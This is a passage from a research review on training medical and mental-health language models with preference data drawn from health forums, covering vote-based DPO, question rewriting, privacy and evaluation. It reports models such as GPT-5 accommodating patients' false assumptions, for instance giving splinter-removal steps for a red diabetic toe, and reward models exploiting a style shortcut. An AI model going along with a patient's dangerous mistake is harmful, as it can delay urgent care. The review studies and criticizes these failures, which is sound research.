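| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Accommodated it | Corrected without accommodating, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 26% |
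| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 20% |

At least 61% of GPT-5's answers did both. In Sambara and colleagues' version of the toe question, the patient said her toe was red. GPT-5 warned that diabetic feet can become infected quickly and that she shouldn't remove the splinter if the toe was red, but then continued, "That said, here's how to approach this safely." The physicians also read ten GPT-5 answers that corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. Medical training didn't seem to help, since MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, accommodated mistakes about as often as Llama.

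The models often accommodated false assumptions even after being told about them, so failing to notice them wasn't the main problem. When the researchers listed the false assumptions in the prompt, GPT-5 corrected at least one every time but still accommodated them in 60% of its answers. Claude accommodated them in 33% of its answers, down from 60% without the list. Asking the models to find the assumptions before answering helped Llama and Qwen considerably, but changed GPT-5's rate by only one percentage point. Giving the models medical reference texts made them accommodate false assumptions less often, but also correct fewer of them. The researchers suspect that training is partly responsible, because helpfulness in training often means answering the question, and the person who asked it often determines the reward.

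The dataset includes only questions that a doctor redirected, so the doctors succeed every time by construction. The results therefore don't show that doctors redirect more reliably than models. Nobody has counted the questions where a forum doctor went along with a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the doctors who redirected could also have been wrong in some cases.

The test for accommodation is also strict. In another of the paper's examples, a tired, constipated 52-year-old man with rectal bleeding assumes he has a hemorrhoid and asks how to treat it. An answer that told him to see a doctor soon about possible cancer, and to eat more fiber in the meantime, would probably fail, though some clinicians would consider it good. The strict rule makes more sense in the toe example, where instructions could lead the patient to delay urgent care.

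### Choosing which replies to train on

Pairing every clinician's reply with a model's answer and marking the clinician's as chosen would be a poor way to teach redirection. The clinician's reply would be shorter and more hurried in most pairs, but GPT-5 could find a redirection in only about one pair in 30. DPO would mostly teach the model to write brief, brusque answers, which patients like less and which often leave something out.

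A developer could instead start with the redirection cases and pair each doctor's reply with a model's answer that went along with the mistake. Style would still be a problem, because the model could learn to prefer the short answer without learning why it was right. To avoid this, the developer could have a language model rewrite the doctor's reply to about the length of the rejected answer, and have a clinician check that the advice hasn't changed. For the toe thread, the new version could say that the man's toe sounds painful, explain why diabetes makes the redness urgent, and tell him where to go today. The main difference between the two answers would then be the rejected answer's instructions for removing the splinter.

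The training data would also need ordinary questions, with direct answers as the chosen responses, or the model might learn to challenge patients who had made no mistake. Sambara and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 questions that doctors had answered as asked, and it never redirected one unnecessarily. That is reassuring about GPT-5, though its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. It is weak evidence about a model trained specifically to redirect. The forum has plenty of ordinary exchanges to train on. The 100 test questions should stay out of the training data so that researchers can use them to check whether the training worked.

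## Experiments that train on forum votes

The most direct test of votes as health-related preference data uses r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community where people in crisis get support from peers rather than medical answers from doctors. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used the community's votes to train a model that drafts supportive replies. Lay raters scored the drafts far above the community's own comments. The study lacks the comparisons needed to isolate the effect of the votes, so they may have contributed little to this result.

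### How LLUMI learned from votes

The researchers collected over 310,000 pairs of a post and a comment. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They then trained it in three stages:

1. SFT on 42,503 comments, using up to three top comments per post, each with a score of at least 2.
2. DPO on 4,390 preference pairs. Some pairs set a comment from the top 2% by score against one from the bottom 15% in the same thread, with a gap of at least 15 points. Others set a post's top human comments against a reply from the stage 1 model, which always counted as rejected.
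3. DPO on 675 further pairs, based on ratings by paid participants.

Like the SteamSHP developers' twofold margin, the 15-point gap removes close results, but the tweezers answer in the toe thread would pass this filter too. Kim and colleagues don't describe any correction for posting time, so early comments keep their advantage. They also don't report how many of the 4,390 pairs compared two human comments. From the other pairs, a model could learn to tell human from machine writing by style alone.

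In the third stage, participants rated a community comment, a reply from GPT-5-nano (a small OpenAI model) and a reply from the stage 2 model. In each pair of replies to the same post, the one with the higher average rating became the chosen answer. Community comments averaged 2.9 out of 5 and both models averaged about 4.3, so most of the chosen answers were probably machine-written. Stage 3 therefore probably trained the model in nearly the opposite direction from stage 2, which had trained it to favor popular human comments over its own replies. The final model also learned from GPT-5-nano's replies, so the stage 2 model is the better test of training on votes.

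### What the raters thought

These are the average ratings for the stage 2 model, from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Community comments | GPT-5-nano | Vote-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection with the poster | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Actionability (practical guidance) | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

The vote-trained model beat the community comments on everything. It was significantly behind GPT-5-nano only on readability and actionability.

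The third stage mainly improved the model's practical guidance. Its actionability rating rose to 4.24, and its gap with GPT-5-nano shrank from 0.35 to 0.08. Kim and colleagues report that the model's lead over the community on connection grew from 48% to 109%, but the model's own rating rose by only 0.08. Most of the apparent growth came from lower ratings for the community's Reddit comments, which averaged 2.69 in the first round and 1.94 in the second. The second round used different posts.

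The safety ratings need the most caution. Participants recruited through the survey site Prolific, none of them clinicians, judged whether a reply avoided "harmful, judgmental, or risky suggestions." A reply to a suicidal person can avoid all of those and still miss a sign of immediate danger.

The researchers also tested LLUMI on CounselBench, a set of mental health counseling questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 4.74 overall, between GPT-4 (4.57) and Llama 3.3 70B (5.00). LLUMI did worse than the three larger models on unsolicited medical advice (0.10 versus 0.01 to 0.05, where lower is better), which is a small warning sign for applying the method to medical questions.

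### Whether the votes caused the gain

Kim and colleagues do not compare LLUMI with the Mistral model they started from. They prompt for a "supportive, empathetic, and helpful comment" that shows warmth and validation, which an instruction-following model can attempt without training on votes. Raters liked GPT-5-nano's replies about as much as LLUMI's, although Kim and colleagues did not train it on r/SuicideWatch votes.

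Two other comparisons are missing. Ratings of the stage 1 model would show how much of the result came from imitating popular comments and how much from comparing them with unpopular ones. The other comparison is with a model trained on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled. If that model did just as well, the original model would have learned nothing useful from the votes.

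The model's writing style is another reason for doubt. On an automatic measure of formality from 0 to 1, community comments averaged 0.53, GPT-5-nano 0.63 and the vote-trained model 0.98. Training the model to imitate r/SuicideWatch comments and to prefer human comments to its own replies should have made it write more like the people there, but it ended up much more formal. Most likely, much of Mistral's original style remained after training, in which case much of its original supportiveness may have remained too.

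The votes may still have helped. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so if popular comments are warmer than unpopular ones, a model can become warmer than any comment it was trained on. The community comments that participants rated may also have been weaker than the top-scoring ones used in training. The study does not show how much of the 1.4-point lead on empathy came from votes.

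A second LLUMI model, which revises a person's draft, shows that votes may be largely unnecessary. It learned by imitating GPT-5-nano's rewrites of randomly chosen comments, without vote labels. Participants preferred its revision to the original comment 82% of the time, and GPT-5-nano's revision 85% of the time. They were less convinced that the revisions kept the writer's content and voice, rating the LLUMI model 2.89 out of 5 for content and 2.67 for voice.

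The instructions for those rewrites also prohibited the model from suggesting hotlines or other crisis resources. Regular users may well find such referrals impersonal, but a clinician judging a reply to someone who is suicidal might look for them. A question about risky suggestions wouldn't reveal that they were missing.

Kim and colleagues write that upvotes may reflect visibility, popularity or what feels good to bystanders, and they want community feedback combined with expert review. They present LLUMI as a writing aid for human volunteers, who would decide what to post.

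### Studies with better comparisons

Several other projects trained models on data from health communities or on Reddit votes, and included some of the comparisons that LLUMI lacks. In the two that tested both imitation and preference training on health communities, most of the improvement seems to come from imitation.

Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, used 4,455 posts from mental health subreddits. They first tried to build rejected answers from downvoted comments, but found these unreliable because votes often reflected engagement rather than relevance. They instead had GPT-4.1 write deliberately bad replies, such as ones that dismissed the poster's feelings. The chosen answer was GPT-4.1's summary of the comments with a score of at least 1, so votes helped to select the source comments but did not rank one answer above another.

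Their main measure was roughly the share of a reply's recommendations that matched the community's advice on similar posts:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi (adapted for medicine) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

DPO raised the score by at most 0.01. It may have made the models less dismissive in ways the score doesn't capture, but it also moved their replies further from the topics of the community's answers. No clinicians scored the replies, and Chandra and colleagues warn against treating a better score as evidence of safety, since communities can pass on stigma and harmful advice.

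Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, used data from eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums. They treated engagement, such as upvotes and long comment threads on Reddit, as a sign that a community had accepted a reply, rather than comparing scores directly. They converted the replies into points in a space where similar texts lie close together. To label two candidate replies to a post, they looked up the replies the community had accepted under similar posts. The candidate with these accepted replies more densely clustered around it became the chosen answer for DPO.

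On Reddit, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 75.4% of the time, but to a model trained only by imitation 53.8% of the time. (The paper's results table gives 53.8%, but its text gives 58.8%.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.12 and 0.15. Imitation alone would then account for the remaining 0.97, enough to beat the untrained model about 72% of the time, or about 68% if the second figure is 58.8%.

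The judges and the domain experts who checked a sample considered only whether a reply was relevant and sounded authentic. In an eating disorder community, an authentic reply could encourage someone to eat less. Gerard and Volkova say that their method reproduces a community's harmful norms and misinformation too.

One failure involves semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. Someone defends buying it from pharmacies that mix their own version, and a community member answers that nobody can guarantee that product's safety. The method had to rank two machine-written candidate replies, neither of which made that point. It ranked an irrelevant definition of the keto diet above a confused question about drug shortages, so DPO would have treated the definition as the good answer.

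### Telling the model whose votes they are

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to account for differences between communities. Their method puts the subreddit's name in front of each post during training, so the model can learn that two groups prefer different answers to the same question. They tested it on ComPRed, a dataset of about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits. ComPRed uses SHP's rule that the preferred comment must be the later one, and also requires that comment to have at least twice the other's score.

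ComPRed also drops a pair if one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other. The doctor's reply in the toe thread has three sentences, so the filter would drop its pair with the friendly user's tweezers answer if that answer had more than 15. This could remove some of the worst length mismatches on a medical forum.

The science part of the dataset includes 12,261 training pairs from r/medicine, 3,057 from r/dentistry and 748 from r/psychiatry, where professionals mostly talk to one another. It has none from r/AskDocs. The closest match in format is r/AskVet, where owners ask about their pets, and it contributes 892 pairs.

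On science questions, GPT-4 judged which of two replies would get more upvotes:

| Comparison on science questions | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| DPO on votes against imitation only, both without the subreddit's name | 55.3% |
| DPO with the name against DPO without it | 55.6% |
| DPO with the right name against the same model given a random one | 55.8% |

The first row compares preference training with imitation, a comparison LLUMI lacks. It suggests that learning from votes makes replies slightly more likely to win votes. The third row shows that the model had learned something specific to each community. The chosen and rejected labels stayed as they were, so this differs from shuffling the votes.

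Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that none of these results measure quality. They asked people to rate replies in the other subject areas but not in science, because rating those would have required expertise. They also told raters to treat factual mistakes as minor errors, which is reasonable for predicting votes on r/AskMen but would be a terrible rule for health advice.

### When mental health professionals rated the replies

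Kursuncu, Padhi and colleagues (2025) came closest to a clinical test in *From Reddit to Generative AI*. From about 396,000 r/Anxiety posts, they kept the 26,450 with at least one comment scoring above 4, and fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on 21,000 of them. Two evaluators with experience in clinical mental health settings assessed 1,400 replies, 350 from each model before tuning and 350 after. A social worker with 16 years of practice led the team.

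Kursuncu and colleagues' results, which include the untuned models, look much less encouraging than LLUMI's. Across the automatic and human evaluations, fine-tuning improved linguistic quality but increased toxicity and bias and made replies less emotionally responsive. They conclude that training on unprocessed social media content is risky.

The study used SFT and votes only to filter the training data, so the models never trained on rejected answers. It also didn't test a model trained on low-scoring comments, and such a model might have been even worse. Its automatic toxicity measure counts profanity, so a kind comment containing a swear word could raise the score. Still, the study shows that a model can get worse after training on comments that a health community liked, which LLUMI's design could not have detected.

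### Adding the asker's reaction

Another way to improve the labels is to combine votes with signs that a reply helped the person who asked. Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025), in *RedditESS*, gave each comment in several mental health subreddits three yes-or-no labels and took the majority:

- Did the poster edit the post, or reply to it, to say that the comments had helped? The answer applies to every comment in the thread.
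- Did the comment have a score of at least 2, without being marked as controversial?
- Did the poster's reply to the comment express thanks and a strongly positive mood?

All three answers in the toe thread pass the test on votes. If the man edited his post to thank everyone, all three would count as effective support. Otherwise, only the answers he thanked warmly would count, and he might well thank the friendly user but not the doctor who told him to go to urgent care.

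Three expert annotators checked 564 comments and agreed with 95% of the "effective" labels but only 27% of the "not effective" ones. Alghamdi and colleagues explain that their method is deliberately strict. That works for choosing examples to imitate, but it is a problem for preference pairs, because experts considered about three-quarters of the potential rejected answers supportive. The researchers then used the labels as preference data and report that this improved their models' supportive replies.

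### The missing test on medical questions

No published study appears to have trained a model on votes from r/AskDocs or any similar medical forum and then had clinicians score its advice. Researchers who use SHP tend to pick other subreddits. Gerard and Volkova validated their method on seven subreddits, including ones on baking, history and human resources, but not r/AskDocs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses subreddits on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. SteamSHP was trained on r/AskDocs pairs, but its developers tested only how well it predicted votes.

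Results from peer support can't fill this gap. People who post on r/SuicideWatch or r/Anxiety are often looking for warmth and understanding, which lay voters can recognize. But on a medical forum, the kinder answer can be more dangerous, as in the toe thread. So even if votes had clearly improved LLUMI, they could still make a medical model worse.

The data for a proper test already exists. SHP has 6,449 r/AskDocs training pairs, more than the 4,390 in LLUMI's second stage. Researchers could make four versions of one model: the original, one trained to imitate the top-scoring answers, one also trained with DPO on the votes, and one trained with DPO on the same pairs with shuffled labels. Clinicians could then compare the replies for accuracy, harm and urgency without knowing which version produced them.

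If the effect of DPO were as small as in ComPO's science results, a split of about 55% to 45%, a study would need roughly 780 comparisons between two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The MOOVE platform collected more than 26,000 such comparisons from clinicians, so a study of this size should be feasible.

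## Experiments that train on forum conversations without votes

A forum thread can be useful for training even without its votes. It contains a patient's account of a problem, the questions other people asked, and usually an attempt at an answer. Several research groups have used these conversations but taken their preference labels from elsewhere. Li and colleagues, who argue that a doctor's question should help confirm or rule out a diagnosis, had a language model make real forum questions better or worse. Other researchers had annotators compare answers, or assumed that a doctor's reply is better than a model's.

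### Making a question better or worse on purpose

Li and colleagues' method, ALFA ("alignment via fine-grained attributes"), trains a model to ask follow-up questions rather than give advice. They searched r/AskDocs posts from 2013 to 2021 for threads in which the first reply asked the patient a question, then used GPT-4o to split the replies into single questions. The resulting dataset, MediQ-AskDocs, contains 24,263 questions from 17,425 threads.

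They chose 4,463 of these questions for training. To get a mix of strong and weak ones, they sampled evenly from eight groups defined by whether the person asking was a verified expert, how the conversation ended, and whether the patient responded positively. They then used a large Llama model to rewrite each question to be better or worse on one of six qualities at a time, aiming to keep everything else the same.

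Here is an invented example from the toe thread, in which someone asks, "Any numbness in that foot?"

| Quality | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Since you stubbed your toe, has any part of that foot felt numb? | Anything off with the foot, feeling-wise or otherwise? |
| Focus | Is the injured toe itself numb? | How are your feet in general? |
| Answerability | If you touch the toe lightly, can you feel it? | Do you have loss of protective sensation? |
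| Medical accuracy | Any numbness? Diabetes can damage the nerves in your feet. | Any numbness? If not, it can't be infected. |
| Diagnostic relevance | Any numbness, or redness spreading past the toe? | Were you wearing socks when you stubbed it? |
| Avoiding bias | How does that foot feel compared with the other one? | The foot isn't numb, is it? |

Each row gives three preference pairs: the better version over the original, the original over the worse version, and the better version over the worse one. With six qualities and 4,463 questions, that makes 80,334 pairs. GPT-4o then judged which question in each pair was better on the relevant quality, and the researchers dropped the pairs where it disagreed with the intended order, leaving 69,141 (86%).

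The judge confirmed 98% of the pairs in which the rewrite was meant to be more medically accurate than the original, but only 71% of those in which it was meant to be less accurate. Some forum questions, such as "Any numbness?", make no medical claim, so they may be hard to make less accurate. The pattern was reversed for diagnostic relevance, at 73% and 91%, perhaps because many of the original questions were already relevant and left little to improve.

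For the main version of ALFA, the researchers used DPO to train a separate model for each of the six qualities, then averaged the models' weights. They also tried pooling all the pairs, and using reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

### How much came from imitation

To test the models, Li and colleagues turned 302 r/AskDocs cases into simulated consultations. The tested model sees the beginning of the patient's story and asks questions, which a second language model answers as the patient, using the information in the thread. A third model decides when to stop asking and picks one of four possible answers to the patient's original question. Only the model that asks the questions changes between tests, so a higher score should mean better questions.

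The researchers trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters:

| Training | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Imitating forum questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Imitating forum questions and improved rewrites | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Preference pairs with a single "better or worse" label | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ALFA, with six separate qualities | 87.8% | 88.1% |

The paper's headline result is a 56.6% reduction in diagnostic errors. This comes from the 8B model, whose error rate fell from 27.48% to 11.92%:

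$$\frac{27.48 - 11.92}{27.48} \approx 56.6\%$$

Training a model to imitate the forum's questions, without preference labels, cut the error rate by 45.7%, to 14.92%. This was about four-fifths of the improvement ALFA achieved. For the 3B model, imitation cut errors by 20.6% and ALFA by 53.8%, so imitation achieved only about two-fifths of ALFA's improvement.

The 8B model may have had little left to gain after imitation. When the researchers gave the answering model all the information in each thread, it chose the right answer 86.75% of the time. The 8B model that imitated forum questions was within two percentage points of that, while the 3B model was almost eight points short. The four-fifths figure could therefore understate what preference training can do on a harder test.

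Some of ALFA's advantage over plain imitation also comes from training on better text. Imitating the improved rewrites along with the forum questions raised the 3B model from 79.0% to 83.8%. ALFA's remaining lead, four points for the 3B model and 2.3 for the 8B model, is a better estimate of what the comparisons added.

It is encouraging that forum questions were so useful, since many came from people with no medical training. Verified experts seemed to ask better questions. When GPT-4o compared human questions with those from several trained models, the experts' questions won 50.5% of the time and other users' won 35.9%. The two groups were responding to different patients, so the comparison between them is rough.

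### Whether six labels are better than one

ALFA's main idea is to split "good" into separate qualities, but the evidence that this helps is weak. The 8B model trained with ALFA got 266 of the 302 cases right, and the one trained on a single "better or worse" label got 259. That gap is 2.3 percentage points, and the standard error of ALFA's score is 1.9 points. Because both models faced the same cases, the significance of the gap depends on how many cases only one model got right. A lead of seven would be statistically significant only if there were nine or fewer such cases. That is possible but unlikely, because the other model would also have to have missed at least 35 of the 36 cases ALFA missed.

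The 3B model showed a larger gap in the same direction, 12 cases, so the six qualities may well help a little. But medical experts preferred each 3B model's questions to the alternatives at the same rate, 59.4%. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the 8B model trained on the single label did slightly better than ALFA, with a win rate of 66.1% against the untrained model compared with ALFA's 65.1%.

Removing one quality at a time gives some idea of which ones matter. Removing "avoiding bias" lowered the 3B model's score the most, by six percentage points. A patient who hears "The foot isn't numb, is it?" may agree without thinking, and a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may stop asking questions. Removing any one of the other five qualities lowered the score by 2.7 to 3.6 points, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

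The reinforcement learning results show that the questions judges prefer are not always the most useful. When the researchers averaged the reward models for the six qualities and trained the 3B model on the result, GPT-4o preferred its questions to the untrained model's 98% of the time. Human experts also preferred them, with a win rate of 86%. Yet this model led to the right answer in 84.4% of cases, less often than the DPO version of ALFA, even though the DPO version's win rate was only 65%.

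Li and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. The simulated patient can answer only from the thread, so it has no answer when a model asks something that nobody on Reddit asked. A real patient might have had one, in which case the test underrates the best questions. Another possibility is that judges reward questions that look thorough. In one published example, a woman writes that her 24-year-old husband wakes up drenched in sweat. The question the experts liked best came from the same reinforcement learning model, which asked whether the sensation was "a deep, intense heat or more of a mild warmth" and whether he sweated all over. The question sounds attentive but doesn't cover fever or weight loss, which a doctor would usually want to know about.

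### What the simulated consultations can't test

OpenAI's o1 model created the test's answer key from the conclusions that people reached in the threads. When medical experts answered the questions, their majority choice matched the key 88.6% of the time, so roughly 34 of the keyed answers are wrong or debatable. ALFA's 88.1% is close to what those experts would have scored. ALFA also got four more cases right than the answering model did with complete information. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, though Li and colleagues see it as a sign that good questions guide the model's reasoning.

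The experts were recruits from Prolific who reported working in health care and passed a short screening test. More of them were nurses than physicians. Their judgments were probably good enough for finding bad questions in a multiple-choice test, but they are weaker evidence than judgments from a panel of doctors with verified credentials.

A simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one because it doesn't forget its medications, misunderstand a word or stop replying. The model picks from four answers, so it never has to come up with a diagnosis or explain it. In the toe thread, a model could ask the right question about numbness and choose "needs care today" from a list, but still write a reply that explains how to use the tweezers.

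ALFA's results are therefore good evidence that forum conversations can teach a model to gather information, but they provide little evidence about the quality of its advice.

### Assuming that the doctor's reply is better

Most other projects of this kind train models to answer patients rather than ask them questions. An early example, ChatDoctor (2023), was trained only to imitate the replies in HealthCareMagic conversations. Consultation sites usually have one reply per question, so building preference pairs from them usually requires finding a second answer.

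Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, gets one by asking a language model to play a non-expert. The doctor's reply from MedDialog is always the chosen answer. The rejected one comes from Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions to give concise, high-level guidance and avoid a detailed discussion of possible diagnoses. Filters then remove very short answers, refusals, repetitive text, and pairs in which the two answers mean nearly the same thing. This yields between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs without any new work by clinicians. (The paper's pseudocode describes a different procedure, in which a language model picks the best and worst of several machine-written answers.)

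This method never checks whether the rejected answer is worse. The imitation non-expert might tell the man with the red toe, "This could be infected, so please see a doctor today," which is concise, high-level and correct. If the doctor on the consultation site had recommended an antibiotic cream, training would still favor the cream. Bhujel wants the reward model to prefer expert answers to "generic or hedged alternatives," but sometimes a generic answer is the safe one. An optional filter adds to the problem by favoring pairs in which the doctor's reply uses more medical terms, which patients may find harder to understand.

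The project's main purpose is privacy. A model can memorize unusual details from its training data, and a patient with a rare combination of symptoms may be identifiable even without a name. Bhujel uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Formally, if $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one example, and $M$ is the training process, then for any set $S$ of possible models,

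$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, including a patient's conversation can make a given outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. The training program limits how much each example can adjust the model, then adds random noise. Bhujel does this during imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, and adds up the privacy loss from all three.

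This protection could be valuable for forum data, since people sometimes delete posts that researchers have already downloaded. But the cap applies equally to private details and rare medical warnings. If only a few conversations show that a red toe is urgent in someone with diabetes, differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from each of them.

Bhujel plans to judge the results with automatic measures. Several compare the model's answer with the doctor's, for example by counting shared phrases or medical terms, and a set of simple checks covers safety. A model can do well on the comparisons by repeating a doctor's mistake.

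### Learning from a few thousand labeled answers

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, started with 3,500 preference pairs based on iCliniq, each labeled for which answer better followed medical guidelines or suited the patient. The labels came from "experts or heuristic signals," but the paper doesn't report how many came from each or explain where the second answer in each pair came from.

GEM is an attempt to get more out of so few labels. The model first learns to imitate the preferred answers. It then writes up to five answers to each question, with its reasoning, and a formula scores them by how certain the model was about each word. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the model is sure of the next word and rises as more words seem plausible:

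$$S = -H_{\text{final}} + \lambda\, \bar{H}_{\text{top}}$$

Here $H_{\text{final}}$ is the entropy at the final answer, $\bar{H}_{\text{top}}$ is the average entropy over the most uncertain words in the reasoning, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An answer scores well if the model was uncertain at points in its reasoning but confident in its final answer. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

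The formula contains no medical information. If the model weighed several options for the toe and then confidently recommended tweezers, it could score as well as if it had confidently recommended urgent care. The method assumes that the model is more likely to be right when it is confident, which is more plausible for math problems than for questions from patients who have left out an important fact.

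Zhao and colleagues tested GEM on 500 pairs that they had kept out of the training data, and counted how often each model picked the answer with the "preferred" label:

| Method | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 65.3% |
| DPO | 70.1% |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 72.5% |
| GEM | 78.2% |

GEM's lead is large enough to be interesting, but the researchers also used these 500 pairs to decide how long to train, which probably inflated the scores somewhat. Like SteamSHP's accuracy at predicting votes, these scores measure only how well a model chooses between existing answers. In the medical test, no one rated new advice written by GEM. If many of the labels came from simple heuristics, a model could score well by learning them.

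### The style shortcut

Another weakness of PrivMedChat's pairs is that the chosen answer always comes from a human and the rejected one from a machine, so a model can tell them apart without learning any medicine. If a reward model ignored content and scored every human reply 5 points above every machine reply, its Bradley–Terry penalty would be about 0.007 per pair, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With the penalty already so close to zero, further training would teach it little else. Some of LLUMI's pairs had the same flaw. Bhujel's filter for similar meaning doesn't prevent it, because answers that differ in content can also differ in style.

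In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found signs of this shortcut in models that answer questions about medical images. Developers often use the dataset's reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be short, while models' answers include long explanations. A model trained on such pairs learned to write short answers and got better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy hardly improved.

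They then made pairs in which both answers had the same style. In one version, both were short like the reference. In the other, they took the model's own answer and changed only the words that made it medically right or wrong, such as "left lung" to "right lung." The table shows accuracy on two sets of radiology questions, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, after training with DPO. The scores before training are calculated from the paper's separate results for yes-or-no and open questions.

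| Training pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| Style not controlled | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both answers in the reference's style | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Training on pairs with uncontrolled style gained about one percentage point. Training on pairs with matched style gained between one and eight points, depending on the dataset and the style used. On VQA-RAD, pairs in the model's own style were barely better than uncontrolled ones.

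The researchers' full method, FIRE-MPO, rewards only the words that differ between the two answers. Ordinary DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, so it doesn't single out the word that matters. FIRE-MPO also trains the model not to commit to an answer when noise hides the relevant part of the image. With the same carefully edited pairs, FIRE-MPO scored 68.1% on SLAKE, compared with 64.3% for DPO.

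A developer could edit forum advice in the same way. For the man with the red toe, the developer could keep the friendly user's reply and change only its instructions, instead of lengthening the doctor's reply.

This would be harder than editing radiology answers, where the mistake is often a single phrase. Many bad health answers are bad because they leave something out, and adding a warning makes an answer longer. When the patient's question is based on a mistake, as in MedRedFlag, most of the reply may have to change.

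ALFA partly avoids the shortcut. In the pairs that compare two rewrites, the same model wrote both questions. In the other pairs, the human original is sometimes the chosen question and sometimes the rejected one, so recognizing human writing doesn't help much. The rewrites can still differ in unintended ways. In the invented toe example, most of the better versions are longer than the original.

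Even when one model writes both answers, its instructions can still make them differ in several ways at once. In *Empathy by Design* (2025), Umucu, Solis and colleagues trained models to answer people who care for relatives with dementia. They told a language model to make each rejected answer rude, cold and full of complex terminology, to recommend medication or supplements in it, and to use 200 tokens. The chosen answer had to be friendly and simple, recommend neither, and use 100 tokens.

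After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's scores from an LLM judge rose from 0.73 to 0.78 for factual correctness and from 0.70 to 0.73 for empathy. The factual gain is odd because the instructions asked for accurate terminology in both answers. Shorter answers may have contained fewer statements for the judge to mark as wrong. The model may also have learned never to mention medication, which would be a problem for a caregiver asking about a missed dose.

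Developers can easily check for the shortcut by having a reward model compare doctors' replies that have each been given one dangerous change with machine-written replies that give sound advice. If it regularly prefers the doctors' replies, it has probably learned to recognize doctors' writing, and training a language model on its scores would be a mistake.

### What preference training adds to imitation

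Good preference pairs are hard to make, so it matters how much they improve a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on several medical tasks. They didn't use forum data, but each of their training sets had fewer than 5,000 examples, about the size a small forum project might manage.

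These results are for Llama 3 8B. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Before training | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
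| Recognizing a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Summarizing a hospital stay (rating from 1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |

Imitation was enough for recognizing a urinary infection, which required applying a clear written rule. DPO helped more with tasks that needed judgment. The exam result is the most convincing, because at least two physicians graded each answer and agreed 97% of the time. The rejected answers were also known to be wrong, whereas a forum's less popular answer might be right.

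The results on urgent messages, which are the closest to the toe thread, are mixed. DPO improved Llama's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.91, but a second model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.88 before training, 0.87 after SFT and 0.85 after DPO. One physician labeled all the messages, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones, where a patient probably most needs good judgment.

The summaries are weaker evidence for DPO. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries, an older Llama model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results. The trained model may have received higher grades because it learned to write like GPT-4.

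Savage and colleagues suggest that including wrong answers in training gives a model a deeper understanding than imitation does. That may be true of the exam questions, but it can't fully explain the results on urgent messages. If a message can only be urgent or not urgent, the right label determines the wrong one, so the rejected answer adds no information. DPO may have helped there because it trains the model differently, or because it gives the model more training, as it took two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

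DPO can appear to work better than it does, as results from a much smaller model show. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters on medical questions with fixed answers. DPO increased the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers from 0.10 to 0.54, which means that a right answer was typically about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one before DPO and 1.7 times as likely afterward. But average accuracy across four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

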